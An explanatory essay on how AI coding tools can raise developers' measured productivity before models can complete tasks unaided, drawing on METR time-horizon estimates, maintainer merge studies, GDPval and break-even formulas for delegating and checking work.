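# Why AI assistance can raise measured coding productivity before models can one-shot tasks

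## What it means to one-shot a coding task, and why productivity can rise first

AI coding tools are programs that write or change software on request. The code comes from a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code, and a software developer usually decides what to do with it. The first widely used tool appeared in 2022, and economists and software researchers have since tried to measure how much these tools add to developers' productivity, roughly the work a developer gets done per hour. Several studies found gains while the models still failed at much of the work developers gave them. A small example shows how both can be true.

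Suppose a developer who maintains a web shop has ten small changes to make, such as adding a button that exports orders to a spreadsheet, and each would take her an hour by hand. She describes each change to a coding model in a few sentences, then reads and tests the code it returns, which takes fifteen minutes per change in total. Four of the ten results are right, and she keeps them. Three are nearly right (the export works but garbles the dates, say), and she repairs each in another half hour. The other three are useless, so she writes the code herself, which takes another hour each. She finishes in seven hours instead of ten, even though the model got only four of the ten changes right on the first try.

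The numbers are invented, and they favor the model because she can tell quickly whether the code works. If checking each change took half an hour longer, the ten changes would take her twelve hours, and she would have finished sooner without the tool.

### One-shot and assisted completion

A model one-shots a task when it finishes the task acceptably from a single instruction, without human help or correction. (Machine-learning papers also use "one-shot" for a prompt that contains one worked example.) The model in the web shop one-shot four out of ten tasks, so its success rate, the share of attempts with an acceptable result, was 40%. An assisted completion is a finished task in which a person instructed the model or checked, corrected or completed its work. All ten changes count as assisted completions, even the three that the developer ended up writing herself, because the work on them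 includes the model's failed attempt.

The 40% is the model's success rate on one kind of task, and it would stay about the same if a beginner gave the model the same ten instructions. The seven hours depend on the person as well as the model. They would change a good deal with a beginner, who might need an hour to notice the garbled dates or might never notice them. The time a person needs to check whether output is acceptable is its checking time, which can't be measured by testing the model alone. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, from a Google research programme on software delivery, describes engineers who save time on writing code and then spend much of the saved time "auditing output or fine-tuning instructions".

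A success rate also means little without a stated standard for success. Code can pass a project's automatic tests, but its maintainers might still reject it because it duplicates an existing function or because nobody else could follow it. The rate also depends on the prompt. Hanselman (2026), in *The danger of glamourizing one shots*, describes a model that builds a copy of Minecraft from one prompt, and points out how much the prompt relies on the name. "Minecraft" stands in for a long specification that the model has already learned. A program that nobody has written before has no such name, so the developer has to supply the detail, and often discovers what she wants only while looking at a first attempt. Hanselman concludes that people should not judge AI-assisted coding by one-shots. That seems right for judging assistance, but anyone who plans to hand over work without supervising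 it still needs to know the one-shot rate.

Coding agents can succeed at many more tasks when people step in to help than they finish alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The total number of successes at that length was therefore more than double the number that the agents achieved without intervention. The comparison is a little rough, since people can intervene because they've changed their minds as well as to correct the agent, and some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway.

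Even when an agent completes a workplace task without help, its success reflects someone's choice of which tasks to delegate. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so the rise could be due to better models or to researchers learning what to delegate. A benchmark removes that ambiguity by giving every model the same tasks, but it also leaves out the developer's skill in choosing tasks, which is part of what makes an unreliable model useful.

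### Three generations of tools

How much a person has to do depends on the kind of tool. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economic study of more than 100,000 developers, divides the tools into three generations.

Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests the next few lines as the developer types, and she accepts them or keeps typing. Interactive agents, which the study calls "sync" agents, followed from early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and revises its work while she watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents, which the study calls "async" agents, work without the developer watching. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. The developer assigns it a task much as she would to a colleague, and it works on a machine in the cloud and returns a finished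 set of changes.

The last two categories overlap. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way, and the practical difference is the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, from which many developers copied code by hand after late 2022, have no category of their own because people use them on many platforms and for many things besides code.

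Autocomplete tools rarely attempt a whole task. They fill in a line or a function, and the developer does the rest, so any productivity gain from these tools comes from assistance. An autonomous agent, by contrast, tries to one-shot each task it receives, and the developer may learn only at the end whether it failed.

### How a change reaches users

Researchers measure all of this in units such as commits, pull requests and releases, which are routine parts of software projects. To add the export button, the developer edits the code and saves each group of related edits as a commit, a recorded change with a short description that anyone on the project can later undo. Once the button works, she opens a pull request, which submits her commits to the team for review. Colleagues read the code, ask for revisions and eventually approve it. Someone then merges it into the project's main version.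 Users get the button only with the next release, when the team packages the main version under a new number and issues it, perhaps with dozens of other changes.

The three generations of tools enter this path at different points. In the scheme of Demirer and colleagues, the work divides as follows.

| Step | Autocomplete | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Developer, with suggestions | Agent, while the developer watches | Agent |
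| Commit | Developer | Developer, with some help from the agent | Agent |
| Pull request | Developer | Developer, with some help from the agent | Agent |
| Review and merge | People | People | People |
| Release | People | People | People |

Many projects keep their code in public on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, where anyone can count millions of commits and pull requests. These counts measure activity, which is intermediate work. Releases, deployed features and resolved issues are final output, since they reach users or close a piece of work. Activity can increase without a matching increase in final output, because an autonomous agent that misunderstands its task still produces code and commits, and quite possibly a pull request, all of which are counted before anyone reviews them.

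### How studies isolate the effect of a tool

Nobody can observe what a developer who used a tool would have done without it over the same weeks, so studies have to construct a comparison to estimate the tool's effect.

In a randomized trial, chance decides which developers get the AI tool, or which tasks they may use it on. If developers chose for themselves, the keenest would adopt the tool first and use it on the tasks that suit it best, and both advantages would look like effects of the tool in a simple comparison. With enough developers or tasks, randomization makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the tool. Randomizing tasks also lets researchers compare each developer's work with and without the tool, which matters because some programmers are much faster than others.

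Randomized trials are expensive and usually small. The alternative is to track developers before and after they choose to adopt a tool, and compare them with similar developers who did not. Suppose adopters go from ten commits a week to eighteen, while their matches go from ten to twelve. Two of the eight extra commits would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect of the tool is six. Demirer and colleagues use this method, but they take each match from the same calendar week one year earlier, because by 2025 so many developers used AI privately that an apparent non-user might well have been a user. The weak point of any such design is timing, since a developer may try a new tool in the same week that a big project begins. To guard against this, the study requires the matches to be similarly active at the moment of adoption, and it runs the same analysis on coding tools without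 AI to see whether a spurious effect appears. These checks make the estimates more believable, but they can't fully replace random assignment.

Both kinds of study report their uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. Suppose a trial finds that tasks took 20% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 2% more. The best estimate is a sizeable saving, but the data are also compatible with no saving. The interval accounts for chance in which developers and tasks ended up in the study, but not for a flawed comparison or for measuring the wrong thing.

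### Reliable enough for what

The question is how a coding tool can raise measured productivity on a given kind and length of task while the model's success rate is still too low for anyone to accept its work unchecked. The claim that productivity rises before models are reliable enough applies to each type of task separately, because the same model may be dependable at ten-minute bug fixes and hopeless at redesigning a payment system. As models improve, they become reliable at longer tasks, and the question shifts to tasks that are longer still.

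Models can now complete much longer tasks on their own than they could in early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete alone at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes at a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models could often finish tasks of more than a working day if the answers were easy to check.

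That is a large proviso. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, using data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that in real work, models can reliably complete only much shorter tasks than benchmark figures suggest.

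*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 82% of whom said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged into the main version. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey. Developers check less consistently before they commit code. Sonar, another vendor of code-checking tools, found that only 48% always check AI-assisted code at that stage. AI agents also do some of the reviewing, and 47% of respondents in the CodeRabbit survey said their organizations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote. The table lists "people" beside review because that is the usual arrangement in 2026, but it is not a fixed rule.

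Measured coding productivity can rise before models can one-shot tasks for two reasons. First, the tool can save real time. The developer in the web shop got ten working changes in seven hours because she could recognize a bad result and knew what to do with it. Second, the choice of measure can exaggerate the gain. If someone had counted her commits or lines of code instead of her hours, the tool might have seemed to help far more than its three-hour saving, or the count might have risen in a week when she saved no time.

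## How often coding models finish work without help

The model in the web shop example completed four out of ten changes on the first try. Real models have no single success rate, because they fail more often as tasks get longer. METR summarizes this pattern with a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, and reports it for success rates of 50% and 80%.

### How METR computes a time horizon

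Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, first timed people with relevant expertise on 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January, METR (2026) adopted an enlarged set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

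The model then tries each task six to eight times. It works as an autonomous agent, with no help after the first instruction. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which success and failure are equally likely. The exponent β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 4.

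A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. METR later found a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too shallow. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the corrected 50% horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes, and the 80% horizon is still a little over an hour.

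Making a task about twelve times shorter quadruples the odds that the model will finish it. A model with a 50% chance of finishing a twelve-hour task therefore has roughly an 80% chance with a one-hour task and a 94% chance with a five-minute task. A developer who accepted five-minute changes without reading them would get a bad one about once in every seventeen.

That is too often for many purposes, so a 99% horizon would be more useful to her. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about eleven seconds, which seems implausible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on the choice of curve.

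In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported much longer horizons, up to 27 hours at 50% for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. METR needed the new tasks because its old set of 228 had become too easy for the best models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) called that set "nearly saturated" early in the year, and METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours measured on it is unreliable. Even the twelve-hour figure for Opus 4.6 was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

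According to METR, 80% horizons have grown at a very similar rate to 50% horizons. If the twelvefold gap between the two for Opus 4.6 still held, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over two hours. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from an older model and an older set of tasks.

### Does a model fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in 2025 for why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of going fatally wrong in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in human time. To finish the task it has to survive all of them, much as a radioactive atom has to survive each minute without decaying. Its chance of success then halves with every additional h of length:

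chance of success = (1/2)^(t / h)

Ord's rule predicts longer 80% horizons than METR estimated for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. The rule is attractive because the 50% horizon, h, determines the whole curve. The 80% horizon is always h × log2(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. For Opus 4.6, that is 4.7 hours using the February estimate of h, or 3.9 hours using the corrected one, but the 80% horizon on METR's fitted curve is about one hour. For the previous model, Opus 4.5, METR originally estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The rule therefore predicts an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

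The table compares the two curves for Opus 4.6, with its horizons rounded to twelve hours and one hour.

| Length of task | Success on METR's fitted curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 99.5% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |

Assuming a constant failure rate overstates how often the model finishes short tasks. For one-hour tasks, it implies that the model fails 6% of the time, while METR's curve implies 20%. For 24-hour tasks, it implies a lower success rate than METR's curve does, although METR had almost no tasks of that length to test this on.

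One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for a model. METR examined GPT-5's performance on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying is therefore unlikely to help with many of the tasks it fails. When a set mixes easy and hard tasks, the hard ones cause failures even at short lengths, and the easy ones keep the success rate up at long lengths. The combined curve drops early and then flattens, even if each individual task has a constant failure rate.

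Some of the gap comes from the curve-fitting, though. METR's formula assumes that success is almost certain on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there can flatten the whole curve. METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. For a 50% horizon of nine hours, Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, which is fairly close to the refitted value.

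Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that one timing in five is off by more than a factor of about three, so some tasks labelled as one hour take much longer, and the model's failures on them lower its measured success rate at one hour. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizon to as much as double. Ord's rule still overestimates reliability on short tasks, but probably by less than the February figures suggest.

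*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take thirty. If models failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, a thirty-minute task would be about fifteen times as likely to go wrong as a two-minute one. The length of a small job is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will complete it, and a model with a long time horizon may still fail at a ten-minute fix.

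### Passing the tests and getting merged

All of these success rates come from automatic scoring, so "acceptable" means the code passed a program's checks. Software maintainers usually want more than that.

In August 2025, METR (2025) tested an AI agent on 18 issues (reported bugs or requested features) from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR scored the agent's solutions with the tests that came with the original human-written changes, then reviewed the code by hand. The agent did substantially worse in the review than on the tests. The comparison was small, and METR's staff did the reviewing rather than the projects' maintainers.

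A larger study followed in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects that counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 pull requests written by five AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

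The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers' verdicts are evidently somewhat arbitrary, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower on merge decisions than on automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

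Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the issue, or broke something else in the project. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. As models improved, more of the failures were of the second kind. Claude 4 Opus had barely more of its solutions accepted than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. That could still matter a lot to a developer working with the model, since working code in the wrong style may be easier to fix than code that doesn't work.

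The models had only one attempt at each issue, whereas human developers normally get comments from a reviewer and revise their work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study measures one-shot success well, but not what the same models could do with help. METR also suggests that the gap between passing tests and writing mergeable code makes one of its earlier results slightly less surprising. Experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, even though the best models already passed the tests on 40–52% of the benchmark's issues.

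The study probably overstates the models' ability in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a pull request included its own tests, which projects often require. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human-written versions, against more than 500 in the August 2025 comparison. On the other hand, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is now well behind the best. Merge rates also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, but that difference largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

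Tests can also be too strict. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that developers write tests to confirm one specific fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work just as well. METR checked for this by showing maintainers the 31 failed pull requests, which covered 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid solution for only one issue. On this benchmark, at least, the tests wrongly accepted far more code than they wrongly rejected.

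Newer models still do worse on everyday work than on checkable tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The test covered only a research group's work, so it can't show how many pull requests the same models would get merged.

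### What makes a task hard to one-shot

Success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents given work by OpenAI's researchers succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. The agents failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, which is the running of a finished model.

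Unstated requirements are a common obstacle. Suppose the web-shop developer asks for her export button but forgets to mention that the shop's accountant uses an old program that accepts dates in only one format. The model can't discover this from the code, and an expert programmer hired that morning would make the same mistake. Many of the maintainers' objections in the merge study arose because the issue described a bug but left out the project's conventions for fixing it. METR designed its own tasks to avoid this problem. They come with complete instructions and clear success criteria, so that people and models who have never seen the project can attempt them on equal terms.

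Slow or missing feedback is another obstacle. If a bug makes a test fail within seconds, an agent can try a fix, check whether it worked and try another if it didn't. But it can't quickly test whether a database design will still suit a shop in two years, or whether an experiment is worth running.

The same lack of feedback makes these abilities harder to train. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because programs can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. METR's November tests fit this explanation. Models failed to design useful evaluations for METR's staff and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness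 may not last.

### How far benchmark tasks resemble real work

Some critics think time horizons reveal almost nothing about real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects first to the tasks. Most involve no other people, a single mistake seldom does much harm, and the environment doesn't change on its own while the agent works. METR scored its original tasks for "messiness", or how much they shared the awkward features of real work. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

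He also argues that METR's human times are too long. METR paid people by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest, and the participants had to learn unfamiliar material. On a few issues from METR's own code, its staff, who knew that code, finished 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. If a task takes a newcomer five hours and a colleague one hour, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates how much time the model can save the colleague.

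METR accepts much of this. It says that a two-hour task should be read as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of an experienced professional's work. Its defenders usually reply that the trend matters more than the level, because horizons still double at the same rate if every human time is too long by the same factor. Witkin answers that the errors may not be uniform. For example, expertise might save much more time on long tasks than short ones, and published solutions could have helped models on some tasks but not others.

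ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested part of this dispute by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

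So the growth in horizons looks fairly solid, and Witkin goes too far in dismissing the measure altogether. But his objection to the horizons' absolute lengths is serious for a developer deciding what to delegate today. If a model has a 27-hour horizon based on newcomers' times, and people who know the code are 5 to 18 times faster, its horizon based on their times would be about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. This conversion is very rough because the speed ratio comes from a handful of issues.

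OpenAI's own research gives a similar result. In October, agents there completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, The Rundown AI reports a figure of 35%, up from 13% in March. If tasks in the two groups typically take three and six hours, a METR-style curve through both points crosses 50% at a little over two hours. The agreement could be partly luck, since OpenAI used different tasks and judged success differently.

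The 80% horizon in real work appears to be very short. Naam's comparison implies about 12 minutes for agents inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. Those estimates are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR, so some of the gap may be due to the extrapolation. Researchers may also delegate some tasks that nobody could complete, which would lower the success rate of even a perfect agent. If 12 minutes is roughly right, an agent working alone fails more than one time in five on jobs longer than a quarter of an hour, and someone still has to identify the failures.

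## When an unreliable attempt still saves time

An agent that often fails can still be worth trying first, as long as a failed attempt costs the developer much less time than a successful one saves. Suppose a task takes her H minutes by hand. Instructing the model takes c minutes and checking its result takes v. The model succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, she throws the result away and does the task herself. On average, trying the model first takes

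c + v + (1 − p)H

minutes. That is less than H whenever

p > (c + v) / H

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. She spends c + v minutes on every attempt, and a fraction p of attempts save her the H minutes of doing the task by hand.

Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand, instructing the model takes 5, checking its output takes 10, and the model succeeds 40% of the time. (These numbers and the variations on them below are invented.) If she does the task by hand whenever the model fails, her average time is 5 + 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 51 minutes, a saving of nine minutes per task. She breaks even if the model succeeds 15/60, or 25%, of the time.

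Out of ten tasks, four take her 15 minutes and six take her 75, so she would have finished most of them faster without the model. But she still finishes all ten an hour and a half sooner than she would without it.

If checking takes 25 minutes instead of 10, the average rises to 66 minutes and the break-even success rate to 50%, so the same model now wastes her time on the same tasks. Even with a 10-minute check, it would waste the time of an expert who could do the task by hand in 30 minutes, because the average would be 15 + 0.6 × 30 = 33 minutes. Whether a model is good enough to try therefore depends on who is using it.

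### Beyond the time horizon

With a break-even rate of 25%, a developer can use a model on tasks well beyond its 50% time horizon. How far beyond depends on how quickly success falls with length. Under the constant failure rate that Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the success rate reaches 25% at twice the 50% horizon. If she wanted to accept code without checking it, and could live with one bad result in twenty, the same rule would limit her to tasks about 7% as long as the horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon, that means four-hour tasks if she checks the work and nine-minute tasks if she doesn't. (This assumes that instructing and checking still take a quarter of the time by hand, which may not hold for longer tasks.)

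Zhao notes in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that Ord now thinks the failure rate probably isn't constant. METR's fitted curves are flatter than Ord's, so they imply an even wider gap between the tasks a developer can delegate with checking and those she can delegate without it.

Better models extend both ranges. In an interview on programmer Simon Willison's blog, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team said that "you can actually one-shot a ton of features with Fable now". That is a company's view of its own product, but if it's right, those features are now in the range where a developer hardly needs to help.

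### Repairs, retries and hidden faults

The basic formula underestimates the model's usefulness because it counts every failed draft as worthless. If the developer could fix each failed draft in 30 minutes, the average would fall from 51 minutes to 15 + 0.6 × 30 = 33 minutes. The web-shop developer, who could repair only half of the failed drafts, averaged 42 minutes.

When drafts are easy to repair, the model can save time without one-shotting any task. If every draft were wrong but she could fix each in 30 minutes, a task would take 45 minutes instead of 60.

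METR's *Research Update* (2025), the comparison on 18 open-source issues, comes close to this case. METR's staff manually reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions and judged none ready to merge. They estimated that fixing one would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours by hand. So even with a success rate of zero, a developer who repaired the drafts could have spent about 36 minutes per task instructing the agent and checking its work before losing time.

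These repair times are very rough estimates. METR's staff made them by comparing each draft with the finished human version, which a developer in the middle of the task wouldn't have. Only four of the 15 drafts passed the tests.

She could also ask the model to try again. If the second attempt is independent of the first, it also has a 40% chance of success, and the average with up to two attempts is 15 + 0.6 × (15 + 0.6 × 60) = 45.6 minutes. If a task that fails once always fails, the second attempt wastes another 15 minutes, and the average is 60 minutes, the same as working by hand. By the same break-even rule, a second attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success, given that the first one failed, is above 25%.

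Attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggested. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents, including many repeated attempts at the same issues. They measured how strongly outcomes clustered by issue, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (all attempts at an issue share one outcome), and found values between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the model and the software around it. Zhao cites a similar finding by Nguyen and Fithian. In METR's data, every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

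With clustering of 0.71 to 0.82, a model with a 40% success rate would succeed on only 7–12% of second attempts after the first had failed. The developer's average would rise from 51 minutes to 56 or 57. But the clustering could well be weaker for her, because her ten tasks may be more alike than the thousands of issues in Srinivasan and colleagues' data, which varied greatly in difficulty.

A plain retry also wastes what she has just learned. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) told ten agents only that their last piece of work was wrong. The agents then repaired between 28% and 60% of newly failing tests, compared with 8–30% when they moved on to the next request. Explaining the problem helped more. For the two models tested this way, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work was wrong. After eight such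 rounds, the two models had still left more than 40% of their mistakes unrepaired. A developer who can describe the fault should therefore do so, and one who can't should probably give up after a try or two.

All of this assumes that she recognizes every bad result. Suppose that one task in ten leaves a hidden fault that takes two hours to put right later. This adds 12 minutes to the average, which rises from 51 to 63 minutes, and the gain becomes a loss. (Her own code has hidden faults too, so only the extra ones count against the model.)

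More checking could recover some of this lost time. If three extra minutes per task caught four out of five of these faults, and each took 15 minutes to fix on the spot, the average would fall to about 58 minutes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a formal model of this trade-off, in which the chance of detecting an error depends on the effort spent checking. The model gives the worker and the institution separate losses from a failure. This matters because a developer who won't have to deal with the fault herself has less reason to spend those three minutes.

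### The calculation with measured times

OpenAI researchers did nearly the same calculation with real data in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to supply tasks from their own work. Other experts then compared each model's result with a human professional's, in most cases without knowing which was which. The 220 tasks in the calculation took professionals an average of 404 minutes by their own estimates, and reviewing a model's result took 109 minutes.

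Their formula for trying the model once and then falling back on the expert is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's running time, R is the review time, and w is the model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred its work. H is the full time by hand, so a failed result has no salvage value. Since M is only a few minutes, the break-even win rate is about 109/404, or 27%.

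The table gives speed relative to an expert working alone, so 1.12× means the expert completes 12% more tasks in the same time.

| Model | Win rate | Running time only | Try once, then do it by hand | Keep trying until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

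GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional if nobody had to check its work. Once Patwardhan and colleagues counted the time spent on reviews and failures, its speed advantage shrank to 12%, which saved about 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. GPT-4o's win rate was well below break-even, so trying it first lost time. O4-mini's win rate was just above break-even, so trying it first made almost no difference.

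The last column applies the average win rate to every attempt, so it assumes a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. That is probably too generous, because failures in coding cluster strongly. Patwardhan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction, since a professional would improve the prompt after a failure and review the next result faster.

The time saved also depends heavily on what counts as success. A model's result counted only if experts preferred it to a professional's, which is a stricter standard than most workplaces would use. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its results "acceptable but subpar", and they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic. If every usable result had counted, GPT-5's success rate would have been above 80%, and trying it first would have taken less than half the time of working alone.

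However, the calculation leaves out the time it takes to write the instructions. These were unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse in a separate test with shorter ones. The calculation also leaves out the damage a bad result can do. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and one of those could cancel the savings from many successful tasks.

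In *Management as AI superpower*, published in One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick repeats the exercise with a later model, GPT-5.2. It matched or beat the experts 72% of the time, and Mollick estimates that it saves three hours on a seven-hour task when checking takes an hour. Without counting time spent writing prompts, the formula gives a saving of four hours, or a little over three with OpenAI's 109-minute reviews. Mollick counts ties as successes and the GPT-5 figure doesn't, so part of the apparent improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 comes from the change in standard.

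### Checking after every step

A developer can also divide a task into steps and check each one before the model starts the next. Suppose a job has ten steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. Without checks, the model finishes the job correctly only 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). If the developer checks every step and has the model redo the bad ones, the job takes about 11 step attempts on average, compared with about 29 (nearly three full runs) if she checks only at the end and starts again after each failure.

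Small changes in reliability per step make a big difference to a model working alone. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the number of steps n that a model can complete with probability s if it gets each step right with probability p:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 90% reliability per step, a model has an even chance of completing six or seven steps in a row, and raising reliability to 99% extends that to 69 steps. The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects itself, but according to the same paper, neither is quite true of real models.

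However, checking every step takes more of the developer's attention, which is usually scarcer than the model's time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between checking each step and checking only the last. If one round of prompting and checking takes t minutes and a step succeeds with probability q, the expected human time for that step is t/q. For a chain of steps with one check at the end, the expected human time is t divided by the product of the steps' success rates.

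For ten steps at 90%, that comes to 11.1t with a check after every step and 2.9t with a single check at the end. The single check saves her time even though the model does far more work. But this assumes that checking the finished job takes no longer than checking one step. If it takes more than about four times as long, stepwise checking is faster. Stepwise checking is also faster if the model's reliability falls to 70% per step, because a complete run then succeeds less than 3% of the time and she would need about 35 final checks instead of 14 small ones.

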